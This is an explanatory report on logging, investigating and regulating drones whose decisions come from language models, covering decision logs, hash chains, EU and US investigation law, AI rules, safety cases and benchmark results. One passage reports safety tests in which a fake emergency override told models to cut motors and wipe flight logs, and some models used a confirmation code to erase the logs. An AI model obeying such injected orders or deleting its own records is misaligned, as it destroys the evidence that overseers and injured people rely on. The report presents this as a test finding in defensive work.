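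DroneServer comes closer to a decision log. Its audit file lists every tool a model requests, including requests the server refuses. Ramos Silva and Burke say they could keep a complete trail because their own program, not a provider's cloud, runs the loop that passes requests to the drone and results back to the model. Each write to the file takes about a millisecond, while a complete request typically took 211 milliseconds in their ArduPilot simulations and 377 in their PX4 simulations.

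### The ethical black box

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and autonomous systems. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to find out how a robot caused an accident, and the public would be unlikely to trust such machines.

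*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder receives sensor data, motor commands and decisions, ideally with the reasons for those decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Each operational record includes both the recorder's time and the robot's, in case their clocks differ, as they may on a drone.

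The draft would need several changes for a drone with a language model:

- Almost every operational field is optional, including the camera image and the decision with its reason. A record with little more than two times and a checksum would comply.
- It has no dedicated fields for the model version, the prompt or a person's approval, although manufacturers can define their own.
- When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest ones. A robot that keeps running after an accident can therefore overwrite the evidence.
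- The checksum reveals accidental damage, but a forger could simply recalculate it.

Investigators can learn less from such a recorder about a language model's decisions than some researchers once expected. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that it would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot had made a wrong decision. That was plausible for the kind of robot the paper discusses, which has a separate ethical reasoning module whose internal states the recorder can store. A language model has no such readable states, and its stated reason may not be the cause of its decision.

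*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with role-playing volunteers in RoboTIPS, the research project that also produced the draft standard. Other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the casualty and witnesses, then considering their accounts alongside the recorder's data. A drone investigation would need interviews too, because a log can show when a pilot tapped "approve" but not what the pilot had noticed.

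### Records designed for language-model agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed a recorder for language-model agents that use software tools. For every action, it stores:

- the action that the model proposed
- the verdict of any automatic safety rule
- any human approval, including the question the person saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
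- the information that the model drew on
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- any other agent that delegated the task

Recording the proposed action separately from the command that ran would be useful on a drone, since a runtime guard may change or block a command. But the list doesn't explicitly include the model's version or temperature setting, and an investigator would need both to attempt a replay.

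The recorder omits the model's reasoning trace by design. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that traces vary between providers, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be contractually off limits. These are fair reasons for a general standard, but in a drone case the trace could show that the model had mentioned a tarpaulin and then ignored it. So it seems better to keep the trace where the provider allows it and label it as the model's own account.

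Structured fields also make records easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned only that one. The team wrote both the incident and the queries, so professional investigators might see a smaller benefit.

A log of actions during a flight can omit what happened between flights. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording a model's whole history, from the selection of a base model through testing and release to later incidents. The record includes people's decisions as well as technical events. An "approval" authorises a change, a "waiver" permits an exception to a normal control, and an "attestation" states, for example, that testing is complete. Each entry names the person responsible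 and gives a reason. Software could then block the release of a new landing prompt until someone had approved it.

In the tarpaulin case, such a trail should show who approved the model for landings and what tests they relied on. The update two days before the accident is harder to record because the provider made it on its own servers, and the integrator's software may not have registered any event. The integrator would need a notice from the provider, or would have to save the version number returned with each reply and check it for changes.

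Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source audit trail and say it adds only modest overhead, but they report no measurements. They acknowledge that an audit trail provides traceability but "not causal explanation".

Emami and colleagues recommend a broader practice called observability, which combines continuous monitoring, automated evaluation and human feedback. They do not specify a log format or estimate the cost. Its main advantage is that it could reveal a problem before an accident. Suppose a fleet's model labelled 140 of 200 landing sites as clear before an update and 170 of 200 similar sites afterwards. Such a large change is unlikely to be due to chance, so the operator should investigate. A small operator that had checked only ten sites since the update would probably miss a change of this size.

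Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that observability tools normally assume an honest operator. The operator can usually edit the logs, which is fine for finding faults but makes the logs less convincing as evidence in a dispute about who caused an injury.

### A field-by-field decision log

The log below combines these proposals and adds the fields needed for a drone. The entries in the right-hand column are invented, like the rest of the tarpaulin case.

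| Field | What to store | Entry for the tarpaulin landing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Drone, flight, entry number, synchronised time | Entry 341, 28 min 25 s after take-off |
| Model | Provider, exact version, request number, settings | Version released two days earlier, temperature 0.2 |
| Instructions | Full prompt, reply format and any retrieved documents | Prompt version 14, free-text description allowed |
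| Image | The exact image sent, its hash and any resizing | Still picture of the field, reduced to half size |
| Other inputs | Telemetry and its age | Battery at 12%, position 0.3 s old |
| Description | The model's raw reply, before software shortens it | "Clear ground" |
| Choice | Available options, chosen option, stated reason | Land here, land on the bare patch or continue; chose "land here" because the ground was clear |
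| Runtime guard | Rules checked, their version and the verdict | Inside the permitted zone, allowed |
| Approval | Person, exact screen contents, display and response times | Words "clear ground" with no picture, approved after 3 s |
| Command | Exact command, with units and altitude reference | Land at the current position |
| Result | Autopilot's reply and what the aircraft did | Accepted, impact 27 s later |
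| Integrity | Hashes of this entry and the previous one | Two 32-byte codes |

The record should include the altitude reference because the same number can mean height above sea level, height above the take-off point or, in one common convention, distance downwards. Ramos Silva and Burke report that five times while they were developing DroneServer, mixing these up turned "20 m above home" into an order to fly underground.

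### Detecting altered entries

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one letter of the data almost certainly changes the code. A hash chain links the entries of a log by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. In practice, H is often SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash.

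A simplified version shows how the chain exposes tampering. Instead of using SHA-256, it calculates each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding a number for the new entry, and keeping the last two digits. The starting hash is 0. A battery level of 12% counts as 12, the label "clear ground" as 1, "covered surface" as 2, and "approve" as 1.

Suppose the integrator later changes the label to "covered surface", so that the pilot seems to have ignored a warning:

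| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 12% | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Model's label | 7 × 12 + 1 = 85 | 85 | 7 × 12 + 2 = 86 | 86 |
| Pilot approves | 7 × 85 + 1 = 596 | 96 | 7 × 86 + 1 = 603 | 03 |

If the integrator changes only the label, the stored hash, 85, no longer matches. If it also replaces 85 with 86, the third entry's hash is wrong. It could recalculate the whole chain, but the last hash would then be 03, and anyone who had saved the original 96 would notice. The chain therefore protects the log much better if the operator regularly sends the latest hash to someone else, such as its insurer.

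Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this with a log of 10,000 simulated events, which they tampered with at ten positions. They compared a plain log with three levels of protection. The first added a hash chain, the second also grouped events into batches with a common hash, and the third published the batch hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many independent computers.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Published batch hashes |
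|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two conflicting logs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry because this design stores each entry's hash only in the next entry. This weakness matters for drones because the final entry may describe a landing that injured someone.

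A blockchain isn't always necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that protected internal storage is enough for a company's own audits, and that firms which already trust the same auditor may find a shared log cheaper and simpler. Public hashes are most useful when the parties never agreed on a neutral record-keeper, as would normally be the case for an injured stranger and a model provider.

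### How much would it cost?

The complete Agent Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event, compared with about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare a batch for publication. These measurements come from an Apple computer and mostly simulated office and coding tasks. A drone's computer would probably be slower, but the delay should still be small compared with the second or more that a cloud model can take to reply.

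Storage is also manageable. A planner that decides every five seconds makes 360 decisions in a 30-minute flight. At 8 kilobytes each, log entries without images take about 2.9 megabytes. Video of the flight at 5 megabits per second would take about 1.1 gigabytes, nearly 400 times as much. Adding a 300-kilobyte still image to each entry brings the log to about 111 megabytes.

Models that control the flight path directly produce far more data. OpenFlyV2 generates waypoints ten times a second, or 18,000 times in half an hour. Log entries of the same size would take 144 megabytes, and saving each picture separately would take another 5.4 gigabytes. Video would be smaller, but compression changes the picture slightly, so a replay might not give the model the same input. A reasonable compromise would be to keep video for the whole flight and exact images for landings and other risky manoeuvres.

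Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing hashes in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events at the blockchain fees they assumed, or about one cent for the 360-decision flight. However, the drone would take more than eight minutes to make 100 decisions, and someone could alter the latest ones before it published their hash. Batches of ten would reduce the wait between hashes to 50 seconds and cost about eight cents per flight.

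### Reconstructing the tarpaulin landing

With the decision log and the autopilot's flight log, an investigator could put together this sequence:

| Time after take-off | Record | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28:23 | Decision log | The software sends the model a picture of the field |
| 28:25 | Decision log | The model returns "clear ground", and the planner chooses to land |
| 28:26 | Decision log | The screen shows the pilot the words "clear ground" |
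| 28:29 | Decision log | The pilot taps "approve" |
| 28:30 | Flight log | The autopilot accepts a landing command from the ground software |
| 28:57 | Flight log | The motion sensors register an impact |

The records would rule out several faults that could have caused the same landing. The reason code in the flight log rules out a battery failsafe. If the image hash in the provider's records matches the operator's, the picture reached the model. The format allowed free text, so it probably didn't prevent the model from describing a sheet on the ground.

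Three explanations would remain: an ordinary misreading of the image, a change in behaviour between model versions, or a random choice between answers of nearly equal probability. Running the stored image repeatedly on both versions could help distinguish them. If the old version returned "clear ground" in 30 of 100 runs and the new one in 95, the update would be the likely cause.

Even then, nobody would know why the new weights make that answer more likely. The pilot took three seconds to approve, but that also doesn't show whether the pilot was careless, because the screen showed nothing else to check. The record of the screen could still help the pilot by showing that the integrator had not supplied a picture.

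### False, missing and lost entries

A hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one. If the camera froze and the software kept sending an old frame with a new time stamp, the log would contain an intact record of a picture taken somewhere else. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that their recorder misses any action that bypasses it, and that nobody can trust new entries once an attacker fully controls the computer.

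Independent records help with both problems. The camera could stamp each frame itself, the provider could keep its own list of requests, and the autopilot already keeps its own log. A false entry in one would then often conflict with the others. The planner should not write the only record of its own decisions, or be able to delete any record.

In safety tests, Ramos Silva and Burke sent models a fake emergency override that told them to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and wipe the flight logs. DroneServer required confirmation before it would erase anything, but it sent the confirmation code to the model itself. Some models persisted, and in individual simulated trials they used the code to erase the logs. The server's separate audit file still listed the requests, but it is unsigned, so it gives an outsider no cryptographic proof of who wrote it.

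If the radio link fails just after a cloud model replies with an order to land, the provider's log will contain an order that the drone never received. Recording the same request number in the provider's and the drone's logs would reveal the mismatch, and numbering the entries in the drone's log would show where any are missing.

Crashes can also destroy the last few seconds of a log, because software often holds new data in temporary memory before writing it to the card. Airliners carry recorders built to survive impact and fire, but the extra weight would be a problem for small drones. Sending a copy by radio is easier, since entries of 8 kilobytes every five seconds need only about 13 kilobits per second, compared with 5,000 for the video. If every copy of an entry is lost, a published hash can prove that the entry existed but cannot recover its contents.

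### Privacy and trade secrets

A useful decision log may include pictures of people in their gardens, the location of a customer's equipment, and how quickly each pilot responds. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible and warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers. But a description can't replace a picture in the log, because the investigator needs to check whether the description is accurate.

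One solution is to encrypt each entry separately, as in the Agent Flight Recorder, where an operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without revealing the others. This works when the operator cooperates and chooses what to disclose, but anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

Operators can also delete routine images after a few weeks. If the chain contains only the hash of each image, deleting the image leaves the chain intact. The main risk is that someone reports an injury after the images are deleted, so operators should probably keep images of landings and near misses longer.

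Hashes can also help protect trade secrets. An integrator could publish the hash of its prompt and keep the text private. In a dispute, an independent expert could check the text against the hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which firms exchange signed references to their private records. Neither method helps if the firm loses the original or refuses to show it.

### When the old model is gone

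Recording a model's version number doesn't ensure that the model will still be available when someone needs to reconstruct a decision. An operator that runs an open-weight model can store a copy, but one that rents a cloud model depends on the provider to keep the old version available, and the provider may retire it within months.

Contracts could require the provider to keep each version for several years, or to deposit it with a trusted third party. Providers may resist because storing and running old models costs money and creates another copy for someone to steal. A cheaper alternative is to test every new version on the same few hundred landing images and save the answers. If the new version performed much worse than the old one on covered objects, that would support the theory that the update caused the accident, but it would not show what output the old version would have given for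 this particular tarpaulin.

### Who may demand the records?

EU Regulation 996/2010 governs civil aviation accident investigations. If the man under the tarpaulin suffered a serious injury, such as a broken leg, Germany's accident investigation authority would have to investigate. The authority can decline to investigate accidents involving many lower-risk drones if nobody dies or is seriously injured.

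Investigators have immediate access to the aircraft, its recorders and any other relevant recordings. They can also examine records held by the owner, the operator and the manufacturer, among others. The regulation doesn't list model providers, but investigators can require witnesses to produce relevant information. That power would probably be harder to enforce against a provider outside the EU. People involved in the accident, including the operator and those who designed or built the aircraft, must preserve the relevant recordings.

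In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates drone accidents, which under its rules include any flight that kills or seriously injures someone. The operator must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes or releases them. The board can also issue subpoenas enforceable in federal court, so it could demand records from an American model provider even though the provider never operated the drone.

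The FAA has narrower powers over records. It can ask for documents that its rules require people to keep, but Part 107 doesn't require a flight log or a decision log. Part 107 does require the remote pilot to report an accident within ten days if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. Neither the EU's investigators nor the NTSB would normally investigate a military strike.

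Safety investigators in the EU and the United States aim to prevent accidents, not to assign liability. EU law restricts the use of their recordings for other purposes, although a court or another competent authority can allow disclosure. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident's cause out of civil damages cases but allows its factual findings. An injured person may therefore need a court order to get the evidence.

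Acting quickly to preserve records could matter as much as having the legal power to obtain them. A cloud provider may delete requests automatically after 30 days and may not know that one of them led to an accident. The operator should therefore send the provider the request numbers on the day of the accident and ask it to keep the records and the model version.

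## What must be documented and checked before such a drone may fly?

Neither the EU nor the United States has an aviation rule that sets a specific test for a drone's language model. Operators of riskier flights must show that the flight as a whole is acceptably safe, but for many of the requirements, their own declaration is enough. Regulators are drafting rules for AI in aviation, but most checks that would suit a language model are still voluntary or exist only as research.

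### Europe's risk assessment for drone flights

For most flights in the specific category, EU Regulation 2019/947 legally requires the operator to assess the risks and get an authorisation from the national aviation authority. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts SORA as one way to meet the legal duty, though SORA isn't law.

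The method works roughly as follows:

1. The operator finds the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people living or working below.
2. It estimates the air risk, which is the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
3. It can lower either risk with suitable measures, such as flying when fewer people are about.
4. A table combines the two risks into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL.
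5. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives on matters such as training, maintenance and design.

Suppose the drone in the tarpaulin case is under a metre across, flies no faster than 25 metres per second, and inspects a line over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. Under SORA 2.5, which EASA adopted in 2025, its ground risk class is 3. If it rarely meets other aircraft, it falls under SAIL II, the second-lowest level.

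SORA also sets how much proof the operator needs. At low assurance, the operator declares that it meets an objective. At medium assurance, it also needs supporting evidence, and at high assurance, a competent third party checks the claim. Most objectives at SAIL II need low assurance or no proof at all, so the authority might never ask how often the model mislabels a landing site. One objective requires the operator to evaluate whether the controls and displays, including the approval screen, suit the mission, but at this level the operator's own inspection can be enough.

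This light treatment makes sense for a drone that might fall anywhere. With 50 people per square kilometre spread evenly, a random patch of four square metres has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing someone. But a landing site selected by a model isn't random. If the model tends to select smooth, flat-coloured surfaces, the drone may land on tarpaulins, tents and picnic blankets more often than it would by chance, and the population figure would then understate the risk.

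### EASA's levels and its two kinds of explainability

EASA has been developing separate guidance for AI in a series of concept papers, which are not binding. It published the second version on 6 March 2024, according to Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The guidance sorts systems by how the person and the AI share the work:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example of a landing |
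|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Informs a person or suggests an action | The model labels the site, and the pilot chooses and flies the landing |
| 2. Human-AI teaming | Carries out actions under a person's direction or supervision | The model proposes a site, and the drone lands after the pilot approves |
| 3. Advanced automation | Decides and acts with little or no supervision | The drone chooses a site and lands, and the pilot can at most override it |

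The tarpaulin drone fits Level 2 best, but the level describes the intended division of work. If a pilot approves everything in three seconds, the system is in practice close to Level 3.

EASA also separates two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operation explainability is for engineers, certifiers and investigators, who need recorded flight data and an understanding of how the system produces its results. Operational explainability is for the people using the system, who need understandable, relevant and reliable information in time to act on it.

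A drone could do well on one and badly on the other. In the tarpaulin case, the decision log would let an engineer rerun the image on two model versions, but the pilot saw only "clear ground". Showing the pilot an enlarged picture would have improved operational explainability without revealing anything about the model's weights.

### The draft European rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and accepted ways of meeting them. It is general, and a second proposal will apply it to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA also wants to allow controlled experiments with AI where the risk is lower.

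The plan covers drones. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA invited comments from both crewed and uncrewed aviation over three months, and EASA's planning document lists makers of unmanned aircraft among the affected parties. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. Until EASA finishes both stages, an operator can use the draft as advice but can't obtain an approval under it.

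It is less clear how far the draft covers language models. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) describes the draft's scope as Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning. Language models could fit this description, since they learn mostly by predicting the next token in unlabelled text. An unofficial essay on the website mefby reports that EASA's concept paper explicitly includes large language models. Ryan reports that the paper's June 2026 version adds Level 3, but the concept paper doesn't determine what the final rules will cover.

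A rented model would be difficult to approve even if the rules covered it. Under EASA's guidance on AI assurance, the applicant should define the conditions in which the model will work, show that the training data represent those conditions, control the training, and verify the result. An integrator that rents a general-purpose model can define the conditions and do much of the verification, but it normally has no access to the training data and had no part in the training.

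EASA's early certification work concerns narrower systems. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI system for detecting other aircraft, which EASA thought might be approved in early 2026. A developer can test such a system by collecting pictures of aircraft at known distances and counting how many it misses, but the task of a general-purpose planner is not as clearly defined.

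### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding, but most of its duties apply to drones indirectly. AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products counts as high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment. Unmanned aircraft, their parts and their remote-control equipment are in the second of the act's two lists of such products, and the high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in that list.

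Article 108 requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules. These include risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to them. A drone maker therefore has to wait for the aviation rules to learn exactly what to document.

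Some uses are high-risk in their own right, whatever machine carries the AI:

| Use of the drone's AI | Likely position under the act |
|---|---|
| Choosing a landing site during a power-line inspection | Requirements arrive through aviation rules |
| Identifying people by their faces from a distance | High-risk; live use by police in public places is banned with narrow exceptions |
| Detecting people for border control | High-risk |
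| Setting priorities for sending emergency services | High-risk |
| Reconnaissance used only by an army | Excluded |

For the high-risk uses in this table, providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A cloud provider might otherwise keep a request for only 30 days.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that are high-risk in their own right, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Because the requirements apply to drone makers through aviation rules, the later date alone does not determine when they must comply.

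The act's military exclusion covers AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies or uses it. If an army lends its reconnaissance drone to the police to search for a suspect, the act can apply to that use. The exclusion leaves armed drones to the law of war and national policy.

Providers of general-purpose models have their own duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The required list includes:

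- the intended tasks and the acceptable-use policy
- the release date and the terms of the licence
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the types and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data

Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models pose what the act calls systemic risk.

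This gives the integrator in the tarpaulin case a legal basis to ask whether the provider intended its model to control aircraft. But the list doesn't include an error rate on aerial images, and it doesn't expressly require the provider to keep old versions running or to announce each update in advance. The integrator would still have to get those commitments by contract.

### The American approach

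The binding American rules set fewer requirements for software. Under Part 107, a drone weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg) needs no airworthiness certificate. The remote pilot must check before flight that the drone is in a safe condition, but the planner does not need FAA approval. An integrator could therefore put a language model on a small drone and fly it within sight without showing anyone a test result, as long as the pilot follows the operating rules.

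The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and creates no duties. It proposes introducing AI gradually, starting where failures do least harm, and relying on existing aviation safety methods and industry standards where possible. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this can blur who is responsible for it.

The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Engineers can test a fixed version before release. A cloud model whose weights stay fixed during a flight counts as learned AI, but the assurance from testing applies only to the version tested.

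The main pending change for drones is the Part 108 rule, under which manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards accepted by the FAA. How much a declaration reveals about a drone's language model would depend on whether those standards cover such models.

### Voluntary standards for engineers and audiences

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, have a joint committee on machine learning. In 2021 it published a statement of concerns explaining why existing methods do not fit machine learning. Engineers developing conventional flight software trace each requirement to particular code and then to a test, which they can't do with a model's weights.

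The committee's planned process standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft in mid-2025. It treats the trained model and its supporting software as one component and defines the range of conditions in which that component may operate, called the operational design domain. For landings, this might specify the height, light, weather and types of surface. The developer has to show that the data and tests cover that range. This would expose an obvious gap, such as a test set with no tarpaulins, but it works less well for a general-purpose model that somebody else trained for thousands of other tasks.

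IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals with transparency. It sets levels from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can therefore score well for users and poorly for investigators. The levels for users show how they build up:

| Level | What the user can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
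| 1 | Documents explaining how the system works, with examples |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | An immediate answer about what the system is doing or why it just did something |
| 4 | An answer about what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user and the circumstances |

The standard defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. A language model makes Levels 3 and 4 look easy because it can answer almost any question fluently, but even a clear answer would not meet that definition if it left out the low battery. The developer would need to test the answers by changing the inputs.

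The RAVEN prototype from Hernandez and Cleland-Huang draws on IEEE's transparency standard, Part 107 and DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, to guide its language-model advisers. Including these in prompts may make the advice more relevant, but it doesn't show that the drone or its advisers comply with any of them.

### Model cards and safety cases

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. These are short documents that describe a model's intended uses, training data and limitations, and give its test results separately for different conditions. Providers of large models often publish similar documents, but the results usually cover coding, mathematics and misuse.

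An integrator would need its own card for the landing task. In an invented example, the card might show that the exact model version detected people in 97% of clear pictures, 80% at dusk and 40% when a sheet partly covered them. An overall average of 95% could hide these differences if the test set contained few covered people.

A safety case goes further. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The model card can supply some of the evidence. A simple case for emergency landings might contain these claims:

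| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises unsuitable surfaces | Tests of the exact version, including covered people and objects | An update, or a site unlike those in the tests |
| The pilot catches the model's mistakes | Simulator trials with planted dangerous sites | Pilots who are more alert in trials than at work |
| A sensor stops the landing if something is below | Bench tests and flight trials | Tall grass, a very flat object or a dirty sensor |

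Such an argument must account for whether the protections fail together. Suppose the model misses 10% of covered people, the pilot misses 20%, and the sensor misses 10%. If these failures are independent, the drone lands on 0.2% of the covered people it encounters (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1). If the pilot simply accepts the model's label, the pilot misses everyone the model misses, and the figure rises to 1%.

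A safety case can also become paperwork that confirms what its writers already believe. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the dangers and that those involved had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. A drone's safety case would deserve more trust if someone outside the project tried to disprove it and the operator updated it after near misses.

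### What a runtime guard would have stopped

Another approach is to limit what the planner can do, because nobody can fully verify it. ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard from ASTM International, describes a design in which a safety monitor watches an unverified function, such as a planner. When that function is about to break a limit, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a higher standard than the planner.

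The result depends on which limits the engineers choose. These are the likely results for the tarpaulin case:

| Guard | Would it have stopped the landing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary around the permitted zone | No | The field was inside it |
| Check for invalid commands | No | "Land at the current position" is a valid command |
| Low-battery rule | No | It could order a landing in the same place |
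| Camera-based person detector | Probably not | The tarpaulin hid the man |
| Downward laser sensor | Possibly | A body would make the surface uneven, but so would tall grass |
| List of surveyed landing sites | Yes, if the field was not on it | The guard would not need to interpret the picture |

The list of surveyed sites is the most reliable of these protections, although someone could still lie down on a surveyed site. A drone with a failing battery may also be unable to reach any site on the list, so the operator would have to plan routes that leave enough reserve charge to reach one.

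The recovery action needs as much thought as the limit that triggers it. If the laser sensor detected something five metres above the tarpaulin, the guard should make the drone climb and move to another site. A guard that responds to every problem with "land immediately" would complete the dangerous landing. With the battery at 12% and an automatic landing set for 10%, the drone may also have little time to do anything but land.

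False alarms matter too. Suppose one in 1,000 chosen sites hides a person, and the sensor detects 90% of those people but rejects 5% of safe sites. In 10,000 landings, it would stop nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 500 safe ones. That may be acceptable for a drone that can hover for another ten minutes. If operators find the interruptions too disruptive, they may loosen the threshold or switch the guard off.

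### UAVBench's results on rules and ethics

Benchmarks could supply evidence for a safety case if their questions resemble the drone's job. *UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025) used language models to generate 50,000 descriptions of drone missions. Software checked each description for missing fields, impossible combinations, waypoints outside the permitted area and unsafe distances between drones. *UAVBench* then added 50,000 generated multiple-choice questions in ten categories, including aerodynamics, energy, rules, ethics and security.

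They tested 32 models. Some of the results on governance were:

| Model | Rules and mission policy | Ethics and safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 76.0% | 75.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 65.5% | 76.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 61.0% | 77.5% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | 49.0% | 91.0% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 11.0% |

The best model on rules and the best model on ethics each got about a quarter of the questions in that category wrong. Models were much better at recognising attacks such as false satellite-positioning signals. The paper's abstract describes performance on policy as strong and ethics as a persistent challenge, but its table doesn't support that contrast. For example, GPT-5 Chat scored more than ten points higher on ethics than on policy.

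The lowest scores probably measure something other than judgement. Picking at random among seven options should score about 14%, so poor judgement alone can't explain Nemotron's 1.5%. The test allowed only 16 tokens per answer, and some models may have started to reason and run out of tokens before giving a letter. Ferrag and colleagues attribute similar scores elsewhere in the test to weak physical reasoning, but their setup can't establish that. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

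### The November 2026 retest

In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models on the 2,000 questions that the original team had validated and used for its own results. Four of these models were structured decision models, which receive the situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Because they don't write text, they can't run out of space or answer in the wrong format.

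The best decision model, H2O Lightning 4B, scored 77.65%, while the best ordinary small language model in the retest, Gemma 3n E4B, scored 70.20%. Three of the four decision models beat every ordinary configuration without extra training on the benchmark. H2O Lightning 4B came within six points of Qwen3 235B, a far larger model that had scored 83.55% in the original test.

This is encouraging for small on-board planners, but Michelson and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the two kinds of model used different prompts, software and numerical precision, and only the decision models had to choose one of the options. Asking an ordinary model for the probability of each letter might close some of the gap. The retest also showed that "C" is the correct answer on the benchmark so often that a program choosing it every time would score 25.3%.

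The most useful result for certification is that the same model file with the same prompt can make a consistently different decision on different hardware, even when the average score barely changes. LFM2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, scored 69.3% on a desktop Mac and 68.3% on a small robotics computer, but its answers differed on 224 of 1,999 questions, or about one in nine. The team reran 20 of these questions three times on each machine, and the differences appeared every time.

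H2O gave the same answer on both machines for 97 of 100 questions, but one of its probabilities shifted by 0.17. If a drone lands only when the probability exceeds 0.5, a shift of that size could change whether it lands. H2O also took about 17 seconds per decision on the board, and the other three decision models answered no questions there. A test report should therefore name the model, the computer and the software, and the tests should run on the equipment that will fly.

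### Why a good score is weak evidence of safe flight

One UAVBench question describes a fixed-wing drone searching near an airport in a strengthening crosswind, with poor satellite positioning and a 30% battery reserve. The benchmark's correct answer is to descend to 60 metres and adjust the search pattern. Michelson and colleagues point out that the benchmark's answer does not prove this would be safe in that airspace. A language model generated both the question and the answer, so a high score partly measures agreement with another model.

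The question also supplies much of what the planner would otherwise have to work out. It states the wind, altitude and battery level correctly, then lists seven options, one of which is right. The tarpaulin drone had to get its facts from a camera, and its mistake was in those facts. A planner could always answer correctly that a drone should not land on a person, and still land on someone because the vision model had labelled the spot as clear ground.

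An average score also doesn't show which subjects the errors were in. Gemma scored 70.20% overall, with 95% on security but only 51% on rules and 47% on aerodynamics. Even within a category, an inefficient route and a fatal landing count as equal mistakes. There are no follow-up questions about what happens after a wrong answer, although in flight each decision changes the situation for the next.

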